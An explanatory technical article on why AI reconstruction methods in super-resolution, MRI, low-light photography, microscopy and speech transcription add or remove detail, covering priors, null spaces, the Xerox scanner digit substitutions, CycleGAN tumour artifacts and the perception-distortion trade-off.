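# When AI reconstruction reports its training instead of the signal: images, MRI, low light and speech

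## How a reconstruction combines measurement and prior

Reconstruction is the computation of a signal from data that record it only in part. The signal may be a slice through a patient's knee, a photograph finer than the camera's sensor could take, or the words somebody spoke into a telephone. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because a physical process turns the signal into data, and the computer has to work backwards. Over the past decade, neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, have taken on much of this work, and pictures have become sharper and scans shorter. The networks also sometimes add something that was never there or leave out something that was, which is usually called hallucination. Engineers used the word long before chatbots made it famous, and at first it was neutral. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes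 a program that enlarged tiny pictures of faces, and uses "hallucinated" for the pixels the program added.

### Four forward models

Let x stand for the true signal, y for the measurement and e for the noise. Then

y = A(x) + e

where A is the forward model, the known or assumed rule by which a true signal produces the measurement. Super-resolution, accelerated MRI, low-light imaging and speech transcription all fit this line, with a very different A in each.

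In super-resolution, which turns a coarse picture into a fine one, A averages square blocks of fine pixels, and each coarse pixel is one of these averages plus some noise. Baker and Kanade wanted to enlarge faces from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, so each small picture gave them 192 measurements for 12,288 unknown pixels. Even with the three slightly shifted copies they used together, there were about 21 unknowns for every measurement.

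An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies rather than pixels. These are the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the picture, and the scanner collects them line by line, which takes time. An accelerated scan skips most of the lines, so at 8x it collects about one eighth of the usual data. Here A computes the frequencies of the image and then deletes the lines that the scanner skipped. Modern scanners have several receiver coils, each with its own view of the body, and these make up for some of the loss. But as Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) point out in their review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, the skipping often leaves A "rank-deficient", meaning that different images can produce identical data.

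In low light A may delete nothing, but each pixel counts photons, which arrive at random. *The Secrets of Non-Blind Poisson Deconvolution* (2023) models the count as y = Poisson(αHx), where H is the blur of the lens and α the amount of light, so the count varies randomly around αHx. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the size of the noise e depends on the light. *Structured Kernel Estimation for Photon-Limited Deconvolution* (2023) uses this property to work out how quality falls as the light dims. The ratio of signal to noise is the square root of the count, so it is 100 at ten thousand photons, about 3 at ten, and 1 at a single photon. A typical low-light scene gives one to ten photons per pixel. The camera's electronics add "read" noise, which *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) treats as a bell curve of constant width, but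 a sensor with no read noise would still have photon noise.

Speech differs from the other cases because nobody can write A down as a rule. The signal x is a string of words, y is a sound recording, and A includes the speaker's voice and accent, the room, the microphone and background noise. A speech recogniser therefore learns to get from y to x directly, using recordings paired with transcripts. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of them. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains its design. Whisper cuts sound into 30-second pieces, an encoder turns each piece into numerical features, and a decoder writes the text bit by bit. The paper describes the decoder as "an audio-conditional language model", meaning that each next word depends on both the sound and which words usually follow the ones already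 written.

### Missing information: two pixels and their sum

Suppose an image has two pixels and the camera records only their sum, which is 10. The true values are (9, 1), but a method that assumes neighbouring pixels are equal returns (5, 5). The usual check passes this output back through the forward model, which here adds the two pixels. The result is 5 + 5 = 10, exactly the measured value, so the output has data consistency, meaning that it reproduces the measurement to within the noise. The true values also add up to 10, so checking against the data cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

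The assumption of equal neighbours is a prior, meaning something a method assumes or has learned about likely signals before it gets the measurement. Adding any amount to the first pixel and subtracting it from the second leaves the measured sum unchanged, so the prior alone determined how the sum was divided. Changes of this kind make up the null space of the forward model. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) calls them "invisible" to the imaging system and splits every image into a measured part and a null part. In the example, (9, 1) is the measured part (5, 5) plus the null part (4, −4). The data determine (5, 5) but give no information about (4, −4). A network trained on pictures with the bright pixel on the left might return (8, 2), and one trained on their mirror images might return (2, 8). Both results would be consistent with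 the data.

Real sensors have the same blind spots, and these can be less obvious. In *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors*, Fu, Litterio and colleagues (2026) built a four-by-four pixel grid whose rows alternate between 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 1, 0. Every two-by-two window sums to 4 and every three-by-three window to 9, just as in a uniform grid of ones. Two sensors, one with pixels covering two-by-two windows and the other three-by-three, would therefore give identical readings for both grids in every position.

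The group's remedy was to measure with several pixel sizes. Three sizes are enough to determine a two-dimensional image if no two of them share a common factor. On a real sensor, with pixels 17, 18 and 19 times too large, the group recovered the fine structure that the small pixels would have recorded, with no prior on the image. For example, in one dimension, the sum of eleven neighbouring pixels minus the sum of ten of them gives the value of the remaining pixel. The measurement determines the null space, so a better algorithm cannot shrink it.

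Where the extra measurements are lacking, the choice of prior determines what appears. *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion* (2025) shows this without a neural network. From the same noise-free data, a prior for smooth images and a prior for flat patches with sharp edges (total variation) gave two visibly different pictures, and both satisfied the measurements. Higher magnification leaves more room for such differences. *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2002) proved that the constraints from the data provide less and less useful information as magnification rises, and that at large magnifications any smoothness prior produces an over-smooth picture, however many coarse images are used.

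### Noisy information: one pixel and a bad reading

The second way for a prior to take over needs no null space. Take one pixel, measured directly. From experience pixels like it have values around 5, with a variance of 1, in a bell curve (a Gaussian prior). The reading is 10. How far should the estimate move from 5 towards 10? That depends on how noisy the reading is. Bayes' rule gives the most probable value as the one that minimises

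(x − 10)² / (noise variance) + (x − 5)²

and setting the slope to zero gives a weighted average, w times 10 plus (1 − w) times 5, where w = 1/(1 + noise variance).

With a noise variance of 0.25, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 9, so the reading has most of the weight. With a noise variance of 9, w is 0.1 and the estimate is 5.5, so the prior has 90% of the weight. The formula is the same in both cases, and 5.5 looks as definite on a screen as 9. The posterior variance would show the difference, since it is 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, barely below the prior's variance of 1. However, most reconstruction methods return only the estimate.

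An output determined in this way is prior-dominated, but it isn't necessarily wrong. If the pixel's true value is about 5, the prior has corrected a bad measurement. If the true value is 10, for example because the pixel lies in a rare lesion, the method has pulled an unusual value towards the usual one. A prior therefore tends to introduce errors in the cases it under-represents.

A prior can reduce error in microscopy when light is scarce. *Poisson wavefront imaging in photon-starved scenarios* (2025) reports recovering a light wave's phase, its position in the wave cycle, from an average of 0.35 photons per pixel. The error was 0.24 of a full cycle without a prior and 0.15 with a total-variation prior. Both runs had the same photon level, so the improvement came from the prior's assumption about what such images look like, which happened to suit these images.

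Longer exposure reduces noise, but recovering missing information requires a new kind of measurement. Averaging 36 readings of the noisy pixel cuts the noise variance from 9 to 0.25, and if the average is still 10, the estimate rises back to 9. Recording the sum of the two pixels 36 times, or a million times, only gives a more precise value of the sum.

In practice, there is no sharp line between measured and unmeasured features. Bhadra and colleagues use a "generalised" null space, which also includes features that the system records so faintly that restoring them to full strength would amplify the noise beyond a chosen tolerance. For example, restoring a feature recorded at a hundredth of its strength amplifies the noise a hundredfold, so for the person reading the image, the feature is effectively unmeasured.

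Transcription also suffers from both noise and missing information. A mumbled word is a noisy measurement, while anything that was never in the sound is missing information. Radford and colleagues found a clear case of missing information during Whisper's development, when the model kept inserting plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong. Many of its training transcripts named the speaker, but thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who that is. Briefly training the model further on transcripts without these names fixed the problem. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI hypothesizes that the model produces text nobody spoke because it combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. This is the same weighted average, applied to words instead of numbers, though nobody can read off the value of w.

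### Why every method has a prior, and what learning changes

When two signals fit the data equally well, a reconstruction needs a prior to choose between them. The simplest MRI reconstruction fills the skipped lines with zeros and transforms the result into an image. This makes the usually false assumption that the missing frequencies in the patient's signal are zero. Even a rule that seems neutral, such as taking the smallest solution that fits the data, is a prior, and in the two-pixel example it gives (5, 5).

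Classical methods make the choice in the open. As Heckel and colleagues set it out, they look for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the mismatch with the data, the second is a penalty on undesirable images, and λ sets the balance between them. In the one-pixel example, R is (x − 5)² and λ is the noise variance. Tikhonov regularisation, one of the oldest schemes, penalises the overall size of the pixel values, which amounts to a Gaussian prior. Compressed sensing, which shortened MRI scans before deep learning arrived, assumes sparsity, meaning that a few building blocks out of many, typically small wave shapes called wavelets, are enough to describe the image. In the two-pixel example, choosing the fewest non-zero pixels gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10), with no reason to prefer one over the other, although the first is a good guess at (9, 1) and the second is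 a very poor one.

A learned prior comes from examples. Baker and Kanade's 2000 program enlarged small images of faces using a collection of training faces. For each spot in the small image, it found the training face that looked most similar there when equally blurred, and copied that face's fine edges. It then searched for the large image that best matched both the copied edges and the small input. The program beat standard interpolation by a wide margin on faces, differed little from it on random images, and did worse on a set of mostly outdoor scenes. Baker and Kanade concluded that the enhancement adds no new information.

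Today's networks often have no separate penalty to inspect. Bhadra and colleagues observe that the training images and the network's structure together impose the prior implicitly. One successful design, the unrolled network, alternates between steps that restore agreement with the data and steps in which a trained network cleans up the image. Suppose that in the two-pixel case the network proposes (9, 3). The sum is 12, which is 2 too high, so the data step subtracts 1 from each pixel and leaves (8, 2). This corrects the sum, but the data step cannot change the difference of 6 between the pixels, which came from the training set alone.

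A hand-made prior can be stated in a phrase like "few wavelets" or "smooth", and specialists recognise its typical failures, such as over-smoothed tissue or cartoonish patches. A radiologist who thinks a smoothing option has washed out a lesion can switch it off. A learned prior describes real anatomy far better, so it produces better images. For the same reason, its errors tend to look like the real anatomy of other people.

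### Errors that look right

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the user. The paper places errors on two axes, impact and plausibility, and sets a threshold for plausibility. Errors above the threshold are hallucinations, whether they harm the device's performance at its task or are benign, and errors below it are ordinary artifacts. The paper's example of an artifact is a CT image with streaks caused by the limited tilt of the scanner. The error is serious, but anyone trained can see it and name its source. The example of a hallucination is a CT image that a network had enlarged fourfold, in which one continuous loop of bowel became two and a plaque-like spot appeared that did not exist. The image looked normal until the researchers compared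 it with the full-resolution original.

The user matters for safety because hospitals have long experience with artifacts, and much of their protection depends on somebody noticing them. An AI device could therefore make fewer harmful errors than the machine it replaces and still leave patients worse off, if nobody catches the errors that remain.

But whether an error looks plausible depends on the reader. The group gives the example of a summary of a patient's record with an invented diagnosis, which would look fine to every doctor except one who knows the patient's history well. The effect of an error depends just as much on the task. If the two-pixel camera returns (5, 5), the error is benign for a reader who wants the total brightness of the region, but impactful for one who is looking for a small bright spot and misses it. Granstedt and colleagues also warn that a benign error can become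 impactful later, when someone uses the image for another purpose.

The drawback is that they don't set a value for the threshold. They say it probably differs by observer and by task, and leave measuring it to future studies. Until then, two laboratories could examine the same images and report different numbers of hallucinations without either having made a mistake.

Other definitions don't depend on whether a false detail would fool a reader. Bhadra and colleagues count false structures that come from the prior and that the data could not stably support, which one can compute given the forward model and the true image. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) counts visible artifacts of the method as Type I hallucinations and plausible false details as Type II, but excludes mere blur. The FDA group would count only Type II. *Data-Consistent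 Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) classifies additions by whether they agree with the measurement. It calls those that contradict the data, like the (9, 3) above, unacceptable, and considers those that fit the data without being warranted by them, like (8, 2), to some extent unavoidable. *HalluGen* (2025) draws a similar distinction and calls the data-consistent kind "extrinsic". Nuclear medicine has its own pair of terms, "factual" and "faithfulness" hallucinations, which *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists alongside the others.

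Some of the disagreement is about purpose. A network's designer needs to know whether an error contradicts the data, because a better design can remove such errors, while a doctor acting on the image needs to know whether anyone would notice the error. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) formally define hallucination in terms of false details transferred into a reconstruction, but accept that the boundary between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination depends on the application.

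*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also from the FDA, counts the removal of true structures as hallucination, along with the insertion of false ones. In this wider sense, a hallucination is plausible content that the true signal does not contain, or the plausible absence of content that it does. This addition matters for any definition, and it is easy to forget because a missing structure leaves nothing to notice. For example, a smooth reconstruction of (5, 5) where the true values were (9, 1) looks like healthy, uniform tissue.

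## First cases of invented detail, and the cost of realism, 2013–2018

### Scanners that changed digits

The first widely known case came from an office scanner that used no neural network. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes a construction plan that came out of a Xerox scanner in July 2013 with wrong floor areas. On the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. One scanner model made the same mistakes every time, and another made different ones on each of three runs. In a cost table scanned some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85, and someone noticed only because such tables are usually in ascending order. The wrong digits were sharp and neatly placed, so they didn't look like errors.

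The errors came from the scanner's file compression, not from text recognition, which was off. JBIG2, a file format for black-and-white scans, lets software save space by storing repeated shapes only once. The scanner cut the page into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, and stored one from each group to use in place of the others. When the comparison was too lax, a 6 was grouped with an 8, and the file showed the stored 8 in its place. Kriesel could tell that the false eights were not smudged sixes because they had the dent on the left side that an eight has and a six lacks.

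The scanner had a prior, in the previous section's sense: a patch that looks roughly like one already stored is another copy of it. When two shapes were close enough, this prior determined the output, and the scanner substituted a real digit from elsewhere on the page. Later networks fail in the same way, although their stock of shapes comes from a training set. Unlike them, the scanner had recorded the 6 clearly, then discarded it. Kriesel reports that even clearly readable characters changed. Comparing the file with the original scan would have exposed the error, and JBIG2's soft pattern matching mode corrects it by storing the differences. Without the original scan or those differences, the 6 could not be recovered.

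Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, confirmed in the comments under *Update on Scanning Issue* (2013) that the company's user guides already warned of character substitution in the mode for the smallest files, which was named "normal". On 7 August Dastin wrote that the factory settings, which used milder compression, were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the error with that compression at a higher resolution, and on 11 August Dastin conceded that a software bug also affected the default and highest-quality modes. In *Xerox Scanning Update*, Xerox (2013) blamed "stress documents" that had small print or stray pixels, or had already been scanned several times. This fits the general pattern, since different shapes look alike when the measurement is poor. The bug was eight years old by then, and Kriesel estimates from resellers' data that it was in hundreds of thousands of machines.

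The patch removed pattern matching but could not restore the old files. According to the PDF Association, an industry group, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) banned the technique, including soft pattern matching, from March 2015 for federal agencies' scans with legal weight. The BSI guideline covers cases where an office destroys the paper after scanning (BSI, 2017), so nothing remains to check the file against.

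### Networks trained to look real

If the 6 had been smudged, the reader would have checked the paper original. Most early networks for enlarging or cleaning images did produce blurry results, because they were trained to minimise the average error. From about 2016 researchers also began to reward realism, mostly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a design from 2014. In a GAN, two networks are trained against each other. The generator produces images, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator's score improves whenever the discriminator fails. This pushes the generator's outputs as a group towards the statistics of the real images, which is why researchers call it distribution matching. The score by itself doesn't depend on whether each output agrees with its input.

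There were good medical reasons to make images sharp. *MedGAN* (2018), a system that translates one kind of medical image into another, made CT images from PET scans, which map a tracer in the body. Hospitals need the CT image to correct the PET scan for the rays the body absorbs, and the correction is accurate only if the bones are sharply detailed. MedGAN therefore added training terms that reward matching the textures of real images.

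The danger became clear the same year. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to turn one type of MRI image, Flair, into another, T1. They used 1,700 slices from a public set of synthetic brain scans, half with tumours and half without, and kept 300 for testing. Then they skewed the training mix on purpose, raising the share of tumour images among the T1 examples from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. At each step they trained three kinds of network, 33 in all:

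- CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections. It has an adversarial score and a second network that must be able to turn the output back into the input.
- A conditional GAN, which learns from matched pairs and whose discriminator sees the input next to the output.
- A plain network that only minimises the average pixel difference from the true T1 image (the L1 loss).

CycleGAN's Flair collection was always half healthy images, so its mismatch with the T1 collection grew as the share of healthy T1 images moved away from half in either direction. The other two models needed paired images, so their Flair images had the same mix as their T1 images.

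The more tumours CycleGAN's T1 training images contained, the more often its translations of the test images showed a tumour, whether or not the patient had one. It removed clearly visible tumours when trained only on healthy T1 images, and added tumours to healthy brains when trained only on images with tumours. If the real collection contains no tumours, a tumour in the output marks it as fake, so the generator scores better by deleting it. CycleGAN also has to turn the output back into the input, but this requirement didn't prevent the problem, because a network can hide the information it needs in faint patterns. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes CycleGAN as having learned to do this.

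The conditional GAN was steadier, but its pixel error still changed with the training mix, and tumours in its images tended to grow as the share of tumour images in training rose. The plain network had the least bias, but it failed badly in one case, when its training images contained no tumours and its test images did. A network trained only on tumour images could still translate healthy brains, presumably because every such image also contains healthy tissue.

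The experiment was limited because the scans were synthetic and a small classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, judged whether a translated image showed a tumour. Cohen, Luck and Honari call the extreme cases a caricature. But the classifier's results probably understate the changes, because in some of their examples it was right for every network even though the tumour had shrunk or grown. The researchers advised against showing such images to doctors for diagnosis but accepted them as extra training data for other software. The 2021 review suggests a partial remedy for scans in which someone has marked the tumours, which is to add a penalty for errors in those areas.

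### The perception-distortion trade-off

Skewed training collections were only part of the problem. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that in general a network cannot be both as realistic and as accurate as possible, even if it is trained on a perfectly representative collection.

"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" (Blau and Michaeli, 2018) separates two quantities that people tend to merge under "quality". Distortion is the average difference between the output and the true signal, for example the mean squared error. Perceptual quality depends on the distance between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real images, regardless of whether each output matches its true signal. This distance determines how often the best possible judge, shown a real image or an output at random, could tell which it was. At distance zero the judge can only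 guess. A program that ignores its input and returns a random real image reaches distance zero, but its distortion is very high.

The reconstruction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of all signals that could explain the measurement, weighted by their probability (the posterior mean). Averaging sharp images whose edges are in slightly different places produces a blurred image that doesn't look like a real photograph. Choosing the single most probable image doesn't solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images drawn from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 identical blanks. Because the blanks are identical, the blank image is 5,400 times as likely as any particular digit image, and as the noise grew, choosing the most probable image replaced more and more digits with blanks.

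Their simplest example is a signal that can be −1, 0 or +1, but the effect also appears without the zero. Suppose the signal is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the sensor's reading is useless. The posterior mean is 0, which is clearly not a real signal. It is always wrong by 1, so its mean squared error is 1. A random guess of +1 or −1 looks real, but it is wrong by 2 half the time, so its mean squared error is half of 4, or 2, which is double that of the posterior mean.

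If the sensor now gives the right sign 90% of the time, the posterior mean after a reading of +1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Two natural ways to produce a realistic output are to draw at random from the posterior, which gives +1 nine times in ten, and to copy the reading.

| Rule | Output | Error, useless reading | Error, reading 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0, or ±0.8 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Random draw from the posterior | ±1 | 2 | 0.72 |
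| Copy the reading | ±1 | 2 | 0.40 |

Whenever information is missing, outputs that vary as much as real signals have a larger mean squared error than the posterior mean. The posterior mean averages over the possible signals, so it varies less than real signals do. Outputs with realistic variation must therefore differ from it, and their mean squared error is larger by the average squared distance between the two.

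Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum mean squared error. A random draw from the posterior is perfectly realistic, and the draw and the truth are two independent samples from the same distribution. Each deviates from the mean by the same average squared amount, and the two amounts add up to exactly twice the minimum error. The increase is often smaller. In the last row of the table, perfect realism raises the error by 11%. The error does double when the measurement gives no information about the signal, which is unfortunately where people most want a sharp picture.

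Between the extremes lies a curve. For squared error, and a particular distance between distributions (Wasserstein-2), *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula that Freirich and colleagues proved in 2021:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

Here D* is the least possible error, P* is the posterior mean's distance from realism, and P is the distance we accept, up to P*. With the useless reading, D* and P* are both 1. The best output halfway to realism is a random +0.5 or −0.5, with an error of 1.25, so the first half of the way adds 0.25 to the error and the second half adds 0.75. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) describes these best outputs as weighted averages of the posterior mean and the most accurate of the perfectly realistic outputs. In this case, averaging 0 and ±1 gives ±0.5.

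Blau and Michaeli also showed that a trade-off exists for every measure of distortion, including those designed to mimic human judgement. They reasoned that allowing more distortion only adds to the possible outputs, so the best attainable realism can improve but never worsen. However, the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that capture the meaning of an image instead of comparing pixels.

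To see whether real systems behave this way, they plotted the distortion and realism of 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold. No program had both low distortion and high realism, and among those that came closest, a gain in one came with a loss in the other. The most realistic programs had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, and so almost twice the mean squared error. This agrees with the theory, although the realism scores were approximate and the theory doesn't require any of the programs to be the best possible.

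The ±1 signal can also show what went wrong with CycleGAN. Suppose the sensor is perfect, so accuracy and realism are compatible, but 90% of the signals in the training collection are positive when the true share is half. To match the collection, the network must turn four out of five negative signals positive. Even perfect measurements don't prevent this, because the collection has the wrong proportions. Blau and Michaeli assume that the realism score compares outputs with the true distribution, which nobody in a hospital can guarantee for rare diseases.

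Compression involves a trade-off among file size, error and realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) explains how Blau and Michaeli added realism to the classical theory of the least error possible at a given file size. The Xerox machines fit this theory quite well, since they made tiny files with crisp characters, some of them wrong. But a compressor has the original and can reduce error by using a larger file, whereas a reconstruction method has only the measurement. So, as *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* notes, some exact results for reconstruction don't carry over to compression.

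### Realism and uncertainty

A later paper ties realism to how unpredictable the errors are. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True* (with a different Cohen), measure the spread of the error by its entropy power,

N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy of the error given the measurement and d the number of pixels. For a single pixel with a bell-curve error this is just the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the true signal given the measurement, which no method can reduce.

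The pixel in the previous section had a noise variance of 9, and after the reading its true value still had a variance of 0.9. A method that always returns the estimate of 5.5 therefore has an error variance of 0.9. A realistic method draws a value from the posterior, and the variance of the draw adds to that of the true value, giving 1.8. The group proves that this doubling isn't limited to bell curves. For any images and any method, perfect realism requires an error variance of at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

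Blau and Michaeli's factor of two is a maximum and this one is a minimum because the two papers define realism differently. Blau and Michaeli's definition considers only the outputs, whereas the one in *Looks Too Good To Be True* considers each output together with its measurement. Copying the ±1 reading satisfies the first definition, since half of the outputs are +1, but not the second, because the truth varies for a given reading while the output does not. Only random draws from the posterior satisfy both.

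*Looks Too Good To Be True* also reports that the trade-off worsens as images get larger. At a fixed distance of 1 from perfect realism, its formula gives a multiplier of about 1.04 for one pixel, 1.75 for a hundred and 1.97 for ten thousand. But the formula depends only on the distance divided by the number of pixels, so a fixed total distance is a much stricter demand on a large image, which makes the result seem less alarming.

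In experiments on fourfold enlargement and on filling in missing parts of pictures, no program combined high realism with low uncertainty, including diffusion models, the successors of GANs. The main results rest on an upper bound for the uncertainty, since estimating entropy in images with many thousands of pixels is close to impossible, but a direct estimate on patches of nine by nine pixels showed the same trend. A larger reservation is that the paper uses "hallucination" more or less as a synonym for uncertainty, so a blurred image that leaves out a lesion would score well. *CHEM* (2025) also objects that measures of this kind grade a whole model and can't identify which part of an image is likely to be false.

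### When a sharp guess is worth having

Blur is not always the better choice. Measures based on squared error penalise every departure from the original, and *Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) criticises them for pushing models towards overly smooth results. People comparing pictures also tend to dislike this smoothness. Blau and Michaeli point out that human raters thought highly of SRGAN, an early GAN for enlarging pictures, although it ranked poorly on every distortion measure they tried. They accept that some applications should favour realism, and name medical imaging as one where accuracy matters most. In film restoration, plausible grass is better than a green smear, and misplaced blades harm nobody. Blur can also do harm, as in MedGAN's case, where soft bone edges would spoil a later calculation.

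Still, the case for sharpness is weaker when somebody has to act on the output. In the example with the 90% sensor, copying the reading gives the right sign 90% of the time and a random draw only 82%. The posterior mean of 0.8 is more useful than either, because its sign is the best guess and its size shows how far to trust it. Anyone who needs a definite answer can round it to +1, but nobody can recover the 0.8 from the +1 alone, since a +1 from a nearly useless sensor looks the same as one from an excellent sensor. The advantage is less clear with images, because a blurred region may be uncertain or may show something smooth, and a viewer can't always tell which.

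It seems reasonable to choose between accuracy and sharpness according to how the image will be used, and software can now offer that choice. *Flow Map Denoisers* is one of several methods that let a user set the balance between an accurate but blurry image and a sharp but partly guessed one. Choosing well would require knowing how often sharp guesses mislead people, which is hard to measure. *HalluGen* describes a circular problem in which studying hallucinations requires labelled examples, but labelling requires experts, who are expensive and often disagree about what they see. The choice also affects people who receive the picture later and had no say in it. A face enlarged from a poor photograph may serve well as a keepsake, but it can be somebody else's face, and neither its sharpness nor its realism would reveal this.

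## Imaging with few photons: dark scenes and microscopes, 2018–2026

A photograph taken in the dark suffers mainly from noise, whereas an enlarged one mainly lacks information. A pixel that receives N photons on average has a signal-to-noise ratio of the square root of N, so the noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons, 10% at 100 and 50% at 4. Halving that percentage takes four times as much light. When the average is 4, about one pixel in fifty records no light and one in twenty records 8 photons or more, even if they all face the same grey wall.

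### Why texture goes first

The one-pixel example in the first section gave the reading a weight of 1/(1 + noise variance), for a prior variance of 1. For any prior variance S, the weight is S/(S + noise variance). Now take a texture such as the weave of a coat, whose brightness typically varies by 10% from pixel to pixel. In photons that is 0.1N, so S is 0.01N². The noise variance is N, and dividing everything by N gives

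w = 0.01N / (0.01N + 1)

A 10% difference between two large areas, such as the coat and the wall behind it, remains detectable in dimmer light because a method can average over many pixels. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the relative noise as much as collecting 100 times the light.

| Photons per pixel | Relative noise | Weight on the data, pixel-sized texture | Weight on the data, patch of 100 pixels |
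|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.80 |

At 4 photons, the data still largely determine the overall shade of the coat, but the prior supplies 96% of the weave.

Training pushes a network towards the same result, although the network contains no such formula. If it learns to minimise squared error on examples from many light levels, its output approaches the posterior mean. As the light falls, that output moves towards the prior, even though the network's parameters don't change. When the coat's weave is lost in the dark, a network trained for accuracy tends to return smooth cloth, and one trained for realism tends to return a plausible weave that may not be the coat's own.

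The opposite error occurs when a network is trained on brighter images than it receives in use. Suppose it gives the reading half the weight, which is right at 100 photons, but only 4 arrive. The noise is then 50%, and half of it passes into the picture as fluctuations of about 25%. These are more than twice the size of the real texture, and the viewer may mistake them for detail.

### Photographs taken in the dark

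Training a network for dark scenes requires knowing what each scene really looked like. For *Learning to See in the Dark* (2018), Chen, Chen and colleagues photographed dark rooms and night streets with two cameras on tripods. For each scene they took one long exposure of 10 to 30 seconds and then, without touching the camera, a series of short ones of 1/30 to 1/10 of a second. The collection has 5,094 short exposures, which look essentially black, and 424 long ones that serve as the true images.

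The network starts from raw data, the sensor's readings before the camera's software processes them. The group multiplies these readings by the ratio of the two exposure times, between 100 and 300, and trains the network to turn the result into the long exposure. The multiplication brightens the noise along with the signal. With 300 times less light, a short exposure has about 17 times the relative noise of the long one (the square root of 300), even before the electronics add more noise. The network must also take over most of the camera's usual processing. Each raw pixel records only one colour through a filter, so the network has to fill in the other two, correct the colour cast and suppress the noise, all in one step.

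Starting from raw data mattered much more for the Sony camera than for the Fujifilm. The group measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure based on mean squared error, where higher is better. When the network received pictures that conventional software had already processed instead of raw data, PSNR on the Sony images fell from 28.9 to 17.4 decibels, which means roughly 14 times the squared error. On the Fujifilm images it fell by only 1.5 decibels.

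Ten paid raters then compared the network's pictures with those of a standard noise filter, BM3D, and with the median of eight short exposures. For exposures 300 times too short, they preferred the network to the filter in 92% of comparisons and to the median in 85%. For exposures 100 times too short, the figures were 59% and 47%. The learned prior therefore helped most where the measurement was weakest, as the table above suggests. However, the raters judged only which picture had higher quality, not which was closer to the truth, so their votes don't show whether the network recovered texture or invented it.

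Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their darkest pictures have lost detail. Adding an adversarial score, as in the GANs of the previous section, significantly reduced accuracy. Their dataset has no people or moving objects, so a network trained on it alone has no examples of faces in the dark.

Much of the newer work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. In low-light imaging, the dark photograph guides those steps. The survey *Diffusion Models for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2025) lists about a dozen of these systems, with PSNR from 18.7 to 28.0 decibels on LOLv1, a widely used set of paired dark and normal photographs. *Diffusion-Based Low-Light Image Enhancement with Color and Luminance Priors* (2026) adds explicit guidance about illumination, shadows and colour, and reports 26.9 decibels. It also claims a record of 0.071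 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people (lower is better). But the survey lists 0.053 for a 2025 method, so the record holds only if the two papers calculate the score differently.

These scores are poor measures of invented content. *Single-Stage Signal Attenuation Diffusion Model for Low-Light Image Enhancement and Denoising* (2026) relies on PSNR and on SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness, and both are averages over the whole picture. A PSNR of 27 decibels means a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. If a model then adds a false detail that covers a thousandth of the picture and is wrong by a tenth of the range, PSNR falls by about 0.02 decibels, far less than the gaps between most competing methods. LPIPS is closer to human judgement, but it doesn't count false details either. The benchmark results of 2025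 and 2026 therefore don't show how often the newer models add things that were not in the scene. Measuring that would require counting false details against the long exposures, which the usual benchmarks don't do.

### Restored microscope images

In fluorescence microscopy, researchers label parts of a cell with dyes or proteins that glow under a laser, but the laser can harm the sample and bleach the labels. *Cellpose3*, a paper on software for outlining cells, explains that this forces researchers to reduce the illumination and accept more photon noise.

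The flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which biologists study for its ability to regenerate tissue, is an extreme case because it flinches under the laser even when anaesthetised. In *Content-aware image restoration*, Weigert, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) imaged preserved worms at both low and high laser power and trained a network on the pairs. They then applied it to live worms imaged with 60 times less light, which means nearly 8 times the relative noise. The method also improved measurement in images of flour-beetle embryos, where a program that outlines cell nuclei scored 0.65 out of 1 for overlap with an expert's outlines, compared with 0.47 after a classical noise filter.

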